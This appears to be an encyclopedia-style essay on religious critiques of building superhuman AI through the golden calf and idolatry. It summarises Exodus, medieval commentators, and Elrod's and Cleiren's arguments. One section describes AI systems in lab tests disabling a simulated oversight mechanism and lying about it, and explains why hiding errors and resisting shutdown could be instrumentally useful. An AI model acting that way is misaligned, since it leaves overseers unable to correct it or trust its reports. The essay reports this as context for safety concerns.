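# Religious responses to building superhuman AI, and the comparison with idol worship

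## The golden calf story and the prospect of superhuman AI

The golden calf is the metal image that the Israelites made and worshipped at Mount Sinai while their leader, Moses, was away. The story is in chapter 32 of Exodus, the second book of the Hebrew Bible. Jews and Christians treat it as the classic case of idolatry, which means giving something else the worship, trust or obedience that believers think is due to God alone. In recent years, religious writers have used the story to describe artificial intelligence (AI). Several companies are trying to build machines that think better than any human, and these writers ask whether the attempt repeats what happened at Sinai. The idol comparison is the claim that building, trusting or obeying powerful AI is a form of idolatry.

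### What happens in Exodus 32

When the story opens, the Israelites have recently escaped slavery in Egypt and God has just given them the Ten Commandments. In USCCB's *Exodus Chapter 20*, the translation published by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, the list begins with the command "You shall not have other gods beside me." God then forbids the people to make an idol or a likeness of anything in the sky, on the earth or in the waters, or to bow down to such things. Later in the chapter, he explicitly forbids "gods of gold."

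The people agree to all this. Moses goes up the mountain for forty days, and the next seven chapters are mostly God's instructions for the tabernacle, a portable shrine where he will live among them. Working Preacher's *Golden Calf* (2024), a commentary for clergy, treats those chapters as a separate block, so that in the plot the people break their promise almost as soon as they make it. Asbury Bible Commentary's *The Golden Calf* points out the irony that God was arranging a visible centre of worship for the Israelites just as they despaired of getting one.

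In *Exodus 32*, the Israelites do not know what has become of Moses, so they gather around his brother Aaron and tell him, "Come, make us gods who will go before us." Some English translations have "a god" instead of "gods", because the Hebrew word allows either. The Israelites want something to lead them through the desert, as Moses had done.

Without arguing, Aaron tells the people to bring the gold earrings that their wives, sons and daughters are wearing. He casts the metal and shapes it with a tool into a calf. This was a natural choice, since young bulls stood for strength, fertility and divinity across the ancient Near East. The Asbury Bible Commentary suggests that the image was really of a full-grown bull and that the biblical writer calls it a "calf" to mock it. The people cry out, "These are your gods, O Israel, who brought you up out of Egypt." Aaron builds an altar in front of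 the calf and announces a festival for the next day "to the LORD", which is how English Bibles usually render the personal name of Israel's God. In the morning the people offer sacrifices, sit down to eat and drink, and get up to revel.

The people credit the calf with a rescue that happened before they made it, and Aaron dedicates the celebration to the God who had forbidden such objects. My Jewish Learning's *The Golden Calf* explains that scholars disagree about whether the people saw the calf as another god, an image of the Lord or a replacement for Moses.

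On the mountain, God tells Moses what the Israelites are doing and proposes to destroy them and make a great nation out of Moses instead. Moses argues that the Egyptians will think God led the Israelites out only to kill them, and that God has sworn to their ancestors to make their descendants as many as the stars. God relents. Moses then comes down with two tablets that God has inscribed, sees the calf and the dancing, and smashes the tablets at the foot of the mountain. He burns the calf, grinds it to powder, scatters the powder on water and makes the Israelites drink it.

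Moses next confronts his brother, Aaron, who first blames the people, calling them "prone to evil". Aaron then implies that the calf formed by itself, saying that they gave him the gold "and I threw it into the fire, and out came this calf!", although twenty verses earlier he shaped it with a tool. Encyclopedia of The Bible's *Golden Calf* calls the excuse "weak to the point of being ludicrous". Rashi, the medieval Jewish commentator, was generally kinder to Aaron. Frederick Greenspahn (2015) reports in *Reading the Golden Calves of Sinai and Northern Israel in Context* that, in Rashi's reading, Aaron may have asked for the jewellery to stall.

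At the end of the story, Moses sees the people "running wild" because Aaron has let them get out of control. He calls whoever is for the Lord to his side, and the men of the tribe of Levi come. On his orders they go through the camp with swords, killing "brother and friend and neighbor", and about three thousand people die. The next day Moses asks God to forgive the rest, or else to blot his own name out of God's book. God refuses, tells Moses to lead the people onward behind an angel, and strikes them with a plague. The Israelites had asked for gods to go before them, and in the following chapter God says he will not travel with them himself, though Moses later persuades him to.

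### Jeroboam's two calves

Golden calves appear again in the First Book of Kings, where a king has them made for political reasons. After King Solomon dies, his kingdom splits. Jeroboam rules the northern tribes, but the temple is in Jerusalem, in the south. In USCCB's *1 Kings Chapter 12*, he reasons that if his subjects keep going there to sacrifice, they will return their loyalty to the southern king and kill him. So he has two golden calves made and sets up one at Bethel, near his southern border, and the other at Dan, in the far north. He also appoints priests from outside the tribe of Levi and invents a feast in a month he chose himself. He tells the people, "Here are your gods, O Israel, who brought you up out of Egypt." In this version of *1 Kings 12*, which matches the Exodus wording above, his words are almost exactly the cry at Sinai.

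The biblical narrator never forgives Jeroboam, and condemns nearly every later northern king for "the sin of Jeroboam". Modern scholars are less harsh. In its notes, the USCCB says the calves were probably a platform for a God whom worshippers imagined standing invisibly on top, much like the winged figures on the ark in Jerusalem. Unlike those figures, which were hidden in the temple's inner room, the calves stood in open courtyards. According to My Jewish Learning, this may be part of why people came to venerate the calves themselves. The prophet Hosea complains of men kissing them.

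The resemblance between the two stories has led some scholars to think that the Exodus account is a hostile rewriting of a northern legend that told approvingly how the first calf came to be. On this theory, Aaron's "out came this calf" is left over from the older version, in which the calf emerged by miracle. *The Decalogue's Opening Laws, Written in Response to the Golden Calf* (2022) goes further and argues that the opening commandments were themselves written later as a point-by-point reply to the calf. No copy of the supposed legend survives, so these theories remain reconstructions. They do give a reason to read Exodus 32 partly as an attack on a rival's shrines, and Greenspahn argues that ancient readers would have recognized the politics. Later believers took their warning from the finished text, whatever its origins.

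### What the AI companies are trying to build

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, but there is no agreed test for it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that more than a hundred experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) require a system to equal or surpass people on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100% using the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Testing for AGI is difficult partly because AI overtook people at some tasks while it still trailed them at others, so there may never be one day when everybody agrees that AGI has arrived.

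Superintelligence, a later stage, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of technology, notes that many leading companies openly aim to build systems within the coming decade that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its more than 71,000 signatories call for a ban on developing such systems until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Religious leaders are prominent among the supporters, and the institute included them in the headline of its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

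Whether such a system would be safe depends largely on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend, or aims that are good. A system that did what a tyrant intended would be aligned only in the first sense. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the intentions that count are those of the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole.

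### How a machine could be dangerous without malice

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. They start with a program that contains a vast quantity of adjustable numbers, feed it examples, and let an automatic procedure change the numbers until the outputs score well. They choose the examples and the scoring, but they cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can go wrong.

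The scoring may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers. The system may also learn the wrong goal even when the scoring is fine. Researchers trained an AI agent (a program that takes actions rather than only answering questions) to collect a coin in a game, always with the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to get the coin, and its score could not reveal the difference as long as the coin stayed there.

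A mistake in a coin game is harmless, but suppose a far more capable system has picked up a slightly wrong goal and runs something important, such as a power grid. People who notice the error will try to correct the system or switch it off, and either step would keep it from reaching its goal. Hiding the error and resisting shutdown are therefore useful to it, whatever its goal is, even a dull one. In laboratory tests, researchers gave AI models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs"; models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done when questioned. That instruction came close to inviting the behaviour, so the result is better evidence of what models can do than of what they are inclined to do. The worry does not require the machine to be conscious. Bengio and colleagues define deception and the other relevant abilities purely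 by a system's outputs and their effects.

AI takeover is the extreme case, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot take back. Official documents generally use the broader phrase "loss of control". The European Union's code of practice for AI developers defines it in terms of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", in a passage reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both systems that actively undermine human control and people who passively cede it. Passive loss could happen without any scheming by the AI, if people hand over one decision after another because the system decides quickly and well, until they can no longer manage without it.

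The active kind requires a system that is able to undermine control, has some tendency to do so, and is in a position that gives it the chance. People control the third condition. Companies may give a system wide access because their competitors do. Bengio and colleagues also raise the possibility that people who grow emotionally attached to AI systems will want to free them from restrictions on ethical grounds.

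Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The fear goes back to Alan Turing and other founders of computing, and some who voice it now have worked inside the leading AI companies. The Jamaica Observer's *Ex-Google worker adds to AI alarm* (2026) reported that Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer who left Google DeepMind in July 2026, warned that September that AI could become uncontrollable and has "the potential to kill us all".

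The blogger religionprof (2026), in *Religion And Rogue AI*, worries less that AI will become sentient and rebel than that "humans will treat the work of their hands as divine". A believer may object to such reverence even if the system is safe, while an engineer may worry about the system whether or not anyone reveres it. Is building superhuman AI like making the golden calf, and if so, does the comparison help anyone judge how dangerous the AI would be?

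## What makes something an idol

Whether building superhuman AI resembles making the golden calf depends on what was wrong with making the calf, and believers have long disagreed about that. Jews and Christians have used the word "idolatry" for at least four offences: worshipping the wrong god, picturing the right God in a forbidden way, treating a made thing as divine, and putting one's final trust in anything less than God. A person could commit one of these offences with an AI system without committing the others.

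### Four meanings of idolatry

The philosophers Moshe Halbertal and Avishai Margalit wrote *Idolatry* (1992), a history of the concept based mostly on Jewish texts. Wendy Doniger, a scholar of Hinduism, reviewed it in The New York Review of Books. She distinguishes worshipping the wrong god from using the wrong image, and matches each to one of the Ten Commandments. The command to have no other gods concerns whom people worship, while the ban on images concerns how they worship, and people can break that ban while praying to the true God.

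Worshipping the wrong god is mainly an act of disloyalty. Biblical writers describe God as a husband and Israel as his wife, so that a sacrifice to another god is adultery. They also describe it as rebellion against a ruler. People can commit either offence without being mistaken about who their spouse or ruler is. Alegría, another reviewer of the book, notes in *‘Idolatry’ by Moshe Halbertal & Avishai Margalit* that the biblical writers may even have accepted that other gods existed and only forbidden Israel to worship them.

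The rabbis' term for idolatry, *avodah zarah*, means "strange worship". Halbertal and Margalit connect it with the "strange fire" that two of Aaron's sons offer to God in Leviticus. The sons die on the spot because they use the wrong ritual, even though they are worshipping the right God. In the twelfth century, the Jewish philosopher Maimonides extended the ban on false pictures to pictures in the mind. He held that God is unlike anything people can describe, so someone who takes the Bible's talk of God's hand literally already has an idol. Halbertal and Margalit see this as a turning point, because from then on an error of belief could be idolatry even without any act.

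Maimonides also explained how people came to treat created things as divine. In Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Foreign Worship and Customs of the Nations*, part of his law code, he traces the practice to the days of Enosh, a grandson of Adam. People reasoned that God had placed the stars on high as his servants, and that a king likes his subjects to honour his ministers. So they built temples to the stars and sacrificed to them, believing God wanted it. Nobody yet thought a star was the only god. Later, false prophets announced that God had commanded the worship of a particular star, and they invented an image of it for everyone to bow to. They said the image could help or harm people, and priests promised that those who served it would prosper. Other impostors then claimed that a star or an angel had spoken to them. Over the generations, most people forgot God and knew only the wood and stone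 they had bowed to since childhood, and the learned knew no god but the stars.

In a later passage on Sefaria, Maimonides rules that anyone who serves any created thing is an idolater, even if they know who the true God is.

Biblical writers also ridicule people who worship objects they have made themselves, especially idols that cannot speak. John Calvin, the sixteenth-century Protestant reformer, does the same in *John Calvin's Institutes Of The Christian Religion, Book 1 (Complete)*, where he repeats a Roman poet's joke about a carpenter who could not decide whether to turn a log into a stool or a god. Calvin thought idolatry began in the mind, which he called "a perpetual forge of idols", because people imagine a god to suit themselves before they make it with their hands. Later writers often quote this as a remark about the human heart and apply it to money or careers. But the Latin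 that The PostBarthian quotes has *ingenium*, which means mind or nature, and Reformation21's *Blog 18* acknowledges that Calvin was talking about physical objects, though it accepts the wider use as fair.

In its widest sense, idolatry can involve trust alone, without bowing to any object. The German reformer Martin Luther set out this meaning in *The Large Catechism*, his 1529 handbook on Christian teaching. In Concordia Publishing House's translation, he defines a god as whatever people expect all good from and run to in distress, so "whatever you set your heart on and put your trust in" is your god. Luther calls money "the most common idol on earth" and adds skill, power, friendship and honour. He had a New Testament precedent in Colossians 3:5, which calls greed idolatry.

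Luther judged what people worshipped by how they behaved. He wrote that those who have money feel as safe as if they were sitting in paradise, and those who lose it despair. He applied the same test to pious Christians, and considered them idolaters if they turned to St Apollonia for help with a toothache or added up their fasts in the hope of earning heaven.

Luther did not want people to stop relying on things. He called creatures "the hands, channels, and means" by which God gives, so a baby rightly takes milk from its mother. He told believers to use worldly goods as a shoemaker uses a needle and an awl, putting them down when the work is finished.

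### What was wrong with the calf

Rashi thought the Israelites at Sinai wanted several other gods. He relied on the verb "go" in their request, which is plural even though the word for "god" need not be. Psalm 106, quoted in AlHaTorah's *Sin of the Golden Calf*, also seems to describe an attempt to replace God, since it says the people exchanged their glory for "the likeness of an ox that eateth grass". But this reading doesn't easily explain why Aaron dedicated the festival to the LORD, or why the people credited the calf with the rescue their own God had performed. The biblical scholar Coogan (2018) concludes in *The Golden Calf Incident* that the calf apparently did not represent another deity.

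The twelfth-century poet and philosopher Judah Halevi argued that the Israelites who made the golden calf meant to worship their own God. In his *Kuzari*, a dialogue between a king and a Jewish sage, the king asks how people who had just heard God speak could worship a calf. The sage replies, in the translation that YUTorah reproduces, that everyone in those days prayed towards an image. Moses had promised to bring something tangible down from the mountain, but he had taken no food and was long overdue, so some of the people asked for an object to look at while they recounted God's wonders. Their offence was to make a forbidden image and to treat "the product of their own desires and hands" as holy without God's command.

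Halevi sees nothing wrong with a sacred statue as such. The cherubim, the winged figures on the ark, were lawful because God had told the Israelites to make them. The makers of the calf acted without any such command, and Halevi compares them to a fool who gets into a doctor's dispensary and hands out the drugs, killing patients whom the right dose would have saved. He also plays down the sin, pointing out that only 3,000 people out of 600,000 worshipped the calf, and that Jews of his own time built houses of worship to suit themselves without thinking it wicked.

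Nahmanides, who lived in Spain a century later, thought that the people wanted a leader, "another Moses", as he puts it in hebrewbible.app's *Kommentar zu Schemot 32:1*, which collects rabbinic comments on the verse. They complained that Moses had disappeared, and nobody had ever taken him for a god. They wanted something to go before them on the road, and did not ask it for life in this world or the next. Nahmanides also argues that if the people had demanded an idol, Aaron's excuse to Moses that he had supplied what they asked for would only have made matters worse. And when Moses came back and burned the calf, nobody tried to stop him, though people who thought he was burning their god would surely have stoned him.

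Two other medieval commentators, Bekhor Shor and Chizkuni, agreed with Nahmanides and asked why Aaron had not simply appointed a man. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Golden Calf (2)* (2019), they answered that Aaron feared a human replacement would refuse to step down when Moses returned, so he chose a harmless figurehead that he could remove without a fight. On Nahmanides' account, the plan went wrong because the people began to regard the calf as a god, and Aaron announced the feast to the LORD to redirect them. This account helps explain the killings, since those who died had sacrificed to the calf, whatever they had first wanted it for.

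Nahmanides explains the request for a guide better than Halevi does. Halevi has less trouble with the people's later shout that the calf had brought them out of Egypt, since nobody would say that of a new guide.

Modern scholars have tried to settle the matter by asking what the golden calf was. Hundley (2017), in *What Is the Golden Calf?*, compares it with bull images across the ancient Near East. People made these as likenesses of a god who could take the form of a bull, as symbols of a god's strength, or as mounts for a god to stand on. Many scholars think the calf was a mount, as the USCCB's notes suggest for Jeroboam's calves. Hundley objects that nobody has found clear evidence of an animal serving as a platform for an invisible god. The bulls that archaeologists identify as mounts carry a human-shaped figure or have holes where one once stood. He also doubts the calf was a likeness,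 because the Israelites had seen their God only in cloud and fire. He concludes that it was probably a symbol and also worked rather like the standards soldiers carried ahead of them into battle.

Others associate the bull more closely with God himself. PaleoJudaica's *The Golden Calf and Bull-El?* (2022) reports Rami Arav's view that northern Israelites worshipped their God in the form of a golden bull, though the blog's author finds it less clear what the bull represented. Hundley mentions a potsherd from Samaria inscribed with a personal name that could mean either "the LORD is the calf" or "calf of the LORD", so it does not settle the question. The medieval commentator David Kimhi's simpler explanation for Jeroboam's calves was that people mistook the god's vehicle for the god. Sefaria's *Idolatry and faithlessness* compares this to how money turns from a means into an end.

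Hundley thinks the Israelites at Sinai most likely wanted their own God but, alone and frightened in a desert, might have accepted any god who would come. The storyteller leaves their motives vague, intentionally or not, so God condemns them for what they did, whatever they meant by it. If that is right, an engineer could sincerely believe that she is building AI for the glory of God and still be making an idol.

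### Four cases

The table applies the four meanings to four cases: a woman who prays to a chatbot, an official who follows an AI model's advice without reading the files, a company that stakes everything on AGI, and a patient who takes a drug that AI found.

| | Wrong god | Wrong image of God | Made thing treated as divine | Final trust in less than God |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman praying to a chatbot | Yes | Only if she takes it for God's likeness or voice | Yes | Probably |
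| Official following unread advice | No | No | No | Only if he relies on the model for his security |
| Company staking everything on AGI | No | No | Only if its people revere AGI | If they expect AGI to save them |
| Patient taking the drug | No | No | No | Only if all her hope is in the drug |

Suppose the woman asks the chatbot to cure her son and thanks it when he recovers. She is giving a made thing what believers think is due to God, and Maimonides would not excuse her just because she also believes in God. If she answers that God speaks through the chatbot, she resembles the generation of Enosh, who honoured the stars as God's ministers, or Halevi's Israelites, who chose a way of reaching God without his permission. But it matters what a person is actually doing. Somebody who asks a chatbot to help write a prayer is still praying to God, and a lonely person who types "help me" may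 not be praying at all.

Suppose the official decides claims for disability payments. He shows deference, which means accepting a system's judgement in place of one's own without checking it. He does not worship the model or take it for a picture of God, so the three narrower meanings do not apply. Nahmanides' reading of the calf comes closer, because the official has also found a guide to follow. Rashbam, another medieval commentator in the same collection, compares the calf to *teraphim*, objects of witchcraft that were supposed to tell their owners how to get what they needed. But Nahmanides says the people who deserved to die were those who sacrificed to their guide, which the official does not do.

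On Luther's test, whether the official has made the model an idol depends on why he leaves the files unread. If he is sure that the model cannot be wrong, and feels safe only when following its instructions, then perhaps his heart does cling to it. If he has two hundred files on his desk and wants to go home, he is merely careless. The harm to a claimant who wrongly loses her payments is the same either way, and "negligence" describes what he did to her better than "idolatry" does.

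A company has no heart, so Luther's question applies to its founders, employees and investors. They may be gambling, like the owners of a firm that spends all its money on one oil well. If they want AGI because it will make them rich, then by the standard of Colossians their idol is money. They would be making an idol of AGI itself if they expected it to bring them every good thing and rescue them from every trouble, perhaps including any trouble caused by building it. In Calvin's account, people have an idol in mind before they make it, so they could worship a machine that does not exist yet.

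The patient is the easiest to clear of idolatry. She is using a tool, as Luther's shoemaker uses his awl, and unlike the victims in Halevi's parable, she has a competent doctor to prescribe the dose. If she puts all her hope in the drug and cannot face death without it, Luther might say that it has become her god. The AI's role makes no difference here, because he would have to say the same if a chemist had found the drug by trial and error in 1950.

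### The cost of the widest meaning

Religious critics who want to accuse the official or the company of idolatry usually need Luther's meaning of the word, because people can misuse a machine badly without worshipping it. But that meaning also covers many other things. Halbertal and Margalit observe that people can give absolute value to the state, to a person or a goal, "and even a football team".

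The twentieth-century Protestant theologian Paul Tillich defined idolatry as "the elevation of a preliminary concern to ultimacy", and his best example was religious nationalism. Jewish writers also use the word in this wide sense. Raphael, in *Parashah*, calls nuclear warheads "molten gods", noting that tyrannies parade them to applause, and she extends the phrase to AI-controlled weapons. She worries that such weapons may one day turn on their makers, which would be an excellent reason not to build them even if nobody revered them.

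A critic of idols can go further and suspect every ideal, including the God the critic set out to defend. *Idolatry and Representation* (Batnitzky, 2000) describes how this happened, drawing on Halbertal and Margalit. Francis Bacon replaced the true God with the true science of nature, and Karl Marx with the essence of man, which he thought people had given up for money. Later thinkers held that anything people set up against an idol becomes another idol, so there is no true God left to contrast with idols. Friedrich Nietzsche took the side of the pagans and attacked the God of the monotheists. An AI developer could now tell a priest that the Bible is the priest's idol, and the priest would have trouble explaining why the word applies only to computers.

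Batnitzky's own subject is Franz Rosenzweig, a German Jewish philosopher of the early twentieth century. She argues that, from his point of view, extreme suspicion of idols "takes the critical edge off the concept". It is too easy to tell people not to treat finite things as infinite. Rosenzweig thought that a community living with God always risks idolatry, and that no rule can remove that risk.

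The wide meaning also encourages people to make claims about what is in other people's hearts. Doniger mainly criticizes Halbertal and Margalit for never asking the supposed idolaters how they understand their own worship. Hindus who worship with images have their own ideas about true and false gods, and a critic who has not heard those ideas may accuse them of beliefs they do not hold. Someone working on AGI could fairly make the same complaint.

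Luther told his readers to examine their own hearts. When he accused others, he pointed to their conduct, such as the despair of people who had lost their money. Anyone who says that AGI is a company's idol needs evidence of that kind, such as how the company's leaders behave when someone gives them a good reason to stop.

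## The argument that the pursuit of superhuman AI repeats the golden calf

In *The Silicon Calf*, published in Christianity Today in April 2025, A. G. Elrod argues that the promoters of AGI are making an idol, and cites their own public statements as proof. Elrod teaches English and AI ethics at a university of applied sciences in the Netherlands. Many other writers use the golden calf comparison more loosely. In *What would Jesus say about AI?*, Hamlin (2026) mostly worries that looking up Bible verses on ChatGPT is too easy and too solitary, and resolves to put his phone away for a while during Lent. People from the industry have also raised the comparison. The Christian Post's *Former Google exec warns AI could become idol* (2026) reported that the possibility of AI becoming an idol keeps Vic Gundotra, a former Google executive who has embraced Catholicism, up at night.

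### Elrod's argument

Elrod does not number his steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. People find uncertainty hard to bear, even when they believe in God.
2. To relieve it, they make a visible power that they hope to control.
3. AGI's promoters describe it as a power that will deliver humanity from its troubles.
4. People should look to God alone for deliverance of that kind.
5. So the hope that people place in AGI is idolatrous.

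Elrod takes the first two steps from Exodus. In his reading, when Moses stayed on the mountain too long, the Israelites decided that a God they could neither see nor control was worth less to them than an object they had made. He thinks everyone shares this weakness, himself included. But in Exodus, the only reason the people give for wanting gods to go before them is that Moses has gone and they don't know what has become of him. They don't complain that God is invisible, a motive Elrod has added, as preachers often do. Nahmanides thought the people wanted a new guide and would probably have disputed Elrod's reading.

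An atheist could accept the first three steps without accepting the fourth. The fourth depends on Luther's definition of idolatry, the widest one, in which a person's god is whatever they ultimately trust. Elrod says the calf is "the hope of AGI", not a computer that people bow to, so people can commit this idolatry before anyone has built AGI.

He doesn't ask anyone to abandon the technology. He expects it may help people in remarkable ways, and says he would not refuse a cancer treatment just because AGI had contributed to it. He wants Christians to put AGI "in its proper place" and to tell others that no machine can give them the certainty they want.

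### What the AI leaders said

The argument depends mostly on the claim about how AGI's promoters talk. Elrod supports this claim with short remarks by four chief executives, a summary of a futurist's book, and a comparison that the French president made. Some of these remarks read differently in context.

Elrod quotes a November 2024 prediction by Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, that artificial superintelligence will become "Super Wisdom" and contribute to the happiness of all humanity. The prediction echoes SoftBank's founding corporate philosophy as well as sounding like prophecy. Son explains in *Vision & Strategy*, a message on the company's website, that "Happiness for everyone" is part of that philosophy. In another message, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (2024), he tells investors that he checks the value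 of the company's assets every day and that the company's main objective is to maximize it.

Elrod could have found better evidence against Son. Fortune (2024) reported that he told shareholders "I think I was born to realize ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and that all his earlier investments had been a warm-up. In SoftBank's *It all began with a photo*, he says he has believed for fifty years in machines cleverer than people, since he saw a picture of a microcomputer chip. A good salesman might say the same, but a man who thinks he was born to bring about ASI is close to what Elrod has in mind. Son gave no date or test for his "Super Wisdom", so events cannot refute it. According to RTÉ's *Softbank's Son says super AI could win Nobel Prize* (2025), he later said, less comfortingly, that AI might surpass humans so far that "we become fish".

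Elrod writes that in October 2024 Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, predicted AGI within ten years and said that it "will" cure all diseases. Lifeboat Foundation's *Deepmind chief predicts AI could cure all diseases within a decade* (2024) uses "could" instead, and includes his warning that AI needs careful management. Hassabis repeated the forecast in April 2025. Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025) reports him saying that the end of disease was possible within a decade, and ICAI's *Humanoid Robots and AGI* quotes the same interview, in which he expected AGI "in five to ten years". These forecasts extend into the 2030s, so it is too early to tell whether they are right.

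Elrod quotes only the words "the glorious future" from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Time gives the full sentence, "We love our current products, but we are here for the glorious future." Altman was announcing in a post that OpenAI would now aim beyond AGI at superintelligence, and he added that with superintelligence "we can do anything else". That line would have served Elrod better, since it comes close to Luther's definition of a god. But a month before the post, Altman had guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", with the world carrying on mostly as before. He seems to have moved his high hopes from AGI to superintelligence. In June 2025, he said humanity was close to building superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp*. In November 2026, OpenAI was still writing about it as a future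 development.

Elrod treats Dario Amodei least fairly. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and in February 2025 he commented on an international AI summit in Paris. Elrod reports him as saying that by "2026 or 2027" the world will likely have AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the statement Anthropic published, Amodei said "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and added "almost certainly no later than 2030". Elrod changed "possibly" to "likely" and left out both the later date and the statement's purpose, which was to complain that the summit had paid too little attention to danger. Amodei went on to discuss terrorists using AI to make weapons and AI models that deceive their users. He did expect great benefits, but he also raised a security concern by comparing the geniuses to a new country suddenly appearing on the world stage.

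Amodei's forecast has slipped a little. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that he expected the country of geniuses within a year or two, and in June he again put it a year or two away if AI kept improving at the same rate. By then AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) reported that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Elrod had described such expectations as "anything but objective scientific inquiry", but this one was better founded than he supposed. That does not settle whether anyone is committing idolatry, because people can worship something that really is powerful.

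The remaining two examples are weaker as evidence. Elrod says the futurist Ray Kurzweil welcomes AGI with "religious optimism and fervor" in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, but he quotes nothing from the book to show this. In Elrod's summary, Kurzweil expects AGI to end disease and poverty and to merge with people so that they can overcome even death. This is a form of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their present bodily and mental limits. Of all the hopes on Elrod's list, this one competes most directly with what Christians expect from God. Elrod also hears religious overtones in French president Emmanuel Macron's comparison of building data centres to rebuilding Notre-Dame. But France restored the cathedral about five years after a fire, so a president who wants data centres built quickly has an obvious non-religious reason to mention it.

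### Cleiren's version without the theology

Later in 2025, Marc Cleiren published a version of the comparison that does not require belief in God. Cleiren (2025), in *The Golden Calf of Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post for Leiden University in the Netherlands, says he grew up Catholic and values biblical stories for their symbolic meaning. Like Elrod, he thinks frightened people want certainty. He also compares the materials. The Israelites melted down their jewellery, and AI companies have melted down people's art and knowledge to make the language models behind chatbots. (Aaron did at least ask for the earrings.)

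Cleiren worries that people will treat AI as a "neutral, objective, superior authority" and let it replace their own responsibility. Unlike Elrod's claim that final trust belongs to God, Cleiren's claim that certain decisions belong to people who can answer for them is one that readers of any religion or none can accept. They can also partly check it, for example by asking whose interests a supposedly neutral system serves. Cleiren points out that investors and multinationals often have goals other than the good of ordinary people.

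If an AI system gave better and fairer judgements than any official, and anyone could verify this, Cleiren would lose part of his case, though he could still object that nobody was taking responsibility. Elrod's objection would remain in full, because people would be even more tempted to trust a machine instead of God if it never let them down.

As a remedy, Cleiren wants universities and independent institutions to run AI under the supervision of lawmakers, governments and courts. He hopes that the calf can then become "the finest horse in the stable". Moses ground the golden calf to powder, but Cleiren justifies keeping AI by claiming that the wrong in Exodus was trusting the calf, not making it. This reading permits him to use AI, though it is hard to reconcile with the commandment against making idols. According to a note under his post, ChatGPT suggested some of the references and an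 image generator helped to make the picture.

Public ownership might stop a company from exploiting misplaced trust for profit, but whether it would also correct that trust is less clear. People could easily defer to a university's model more than to a company's because they think the university is neutral.

### Aaron's excuse

Aaron also used the calf to deflect blame, telling Moses that it had simply come out of the fire. In *The Golden Calf and the Glowing Screen*, Craig Frank, a blogger for The Times of Israel, describes organizations that similarly hide behind software. He writes that people who treat AI as an oracle gain "certainty and cover", because they get an answer and nobody can blame them for it. In one of his examples, a school places pupils wherever the AI recommends, then acts surprised when the same kinds of pupil keep ending up in the lower classes. In another, a bank says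 that the AI detected risk, and whole neighbourhoods go without loans.

Frank calls what the people in these examples do "idolatry-by-delegation" because they hand a moral decision to an object, though none of them claims to worship a machine. He would require a human to explain in plain language why they are following the AI's recommendation, and give anyone affected a right of appeal. These are good rules for a bank whether or not delegating the decision is idolatry.

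Frank is writing about organizations that use AI, and does not quote Aaron's words. Aaron's excuse is truer for the companies that make AI than it was for him, because their models do behave in ways that nobody designed. If a model deceives its testers, the developer can truthfully say that no one wrote the deception into it. But the developer selected the training examples, decided what to reward, and chose to release the model. Being unable to predict the result gives developers more reason to be careful about what goes into training.

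Aaron also blamed the crowd, which he said was prone to evil. The AI industry's closest parallel is the appeal to competition. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, said that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Such an appeal may be an excuse, or it may be true. The employees also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development.

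Aaron said that the calf came out of the fire, as if nobody had made it. Amodei (2026) explicitly rejects this kind of account of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the dangers depend heavily on what the builders choose to do, and that it is wrong to think of AI as carrying a fixed chance of disaster. He says he founded Anthropic because he believed a careful company could draw the rest of the industry towards safer practices. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the race.

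The kinder medieval readings of Aaron, in which he was stalling or making a figurehead he could later remove, fit Amodei's strategy better than Aaron's own excuse does. On those readings, Aaron took part to keep a bad situation under control and lost control anyway. Anyone who doubts the strategy can make the same point about Amodei without accusing him of idolatry.

### When hope becomes worship

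Elrod's remark about the cancer treatment creates a difficulty for his argument. If he may accept the treatment, other people may surely hope for it and work towards it. Amodei gives similar reasons for working on AI. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He may be too optimistic, but being too optimistic about a vaccine, for example, is not the same as worshipping it. His reasons also do not look much like the general longing for certainty that Elrod's argument begins with.

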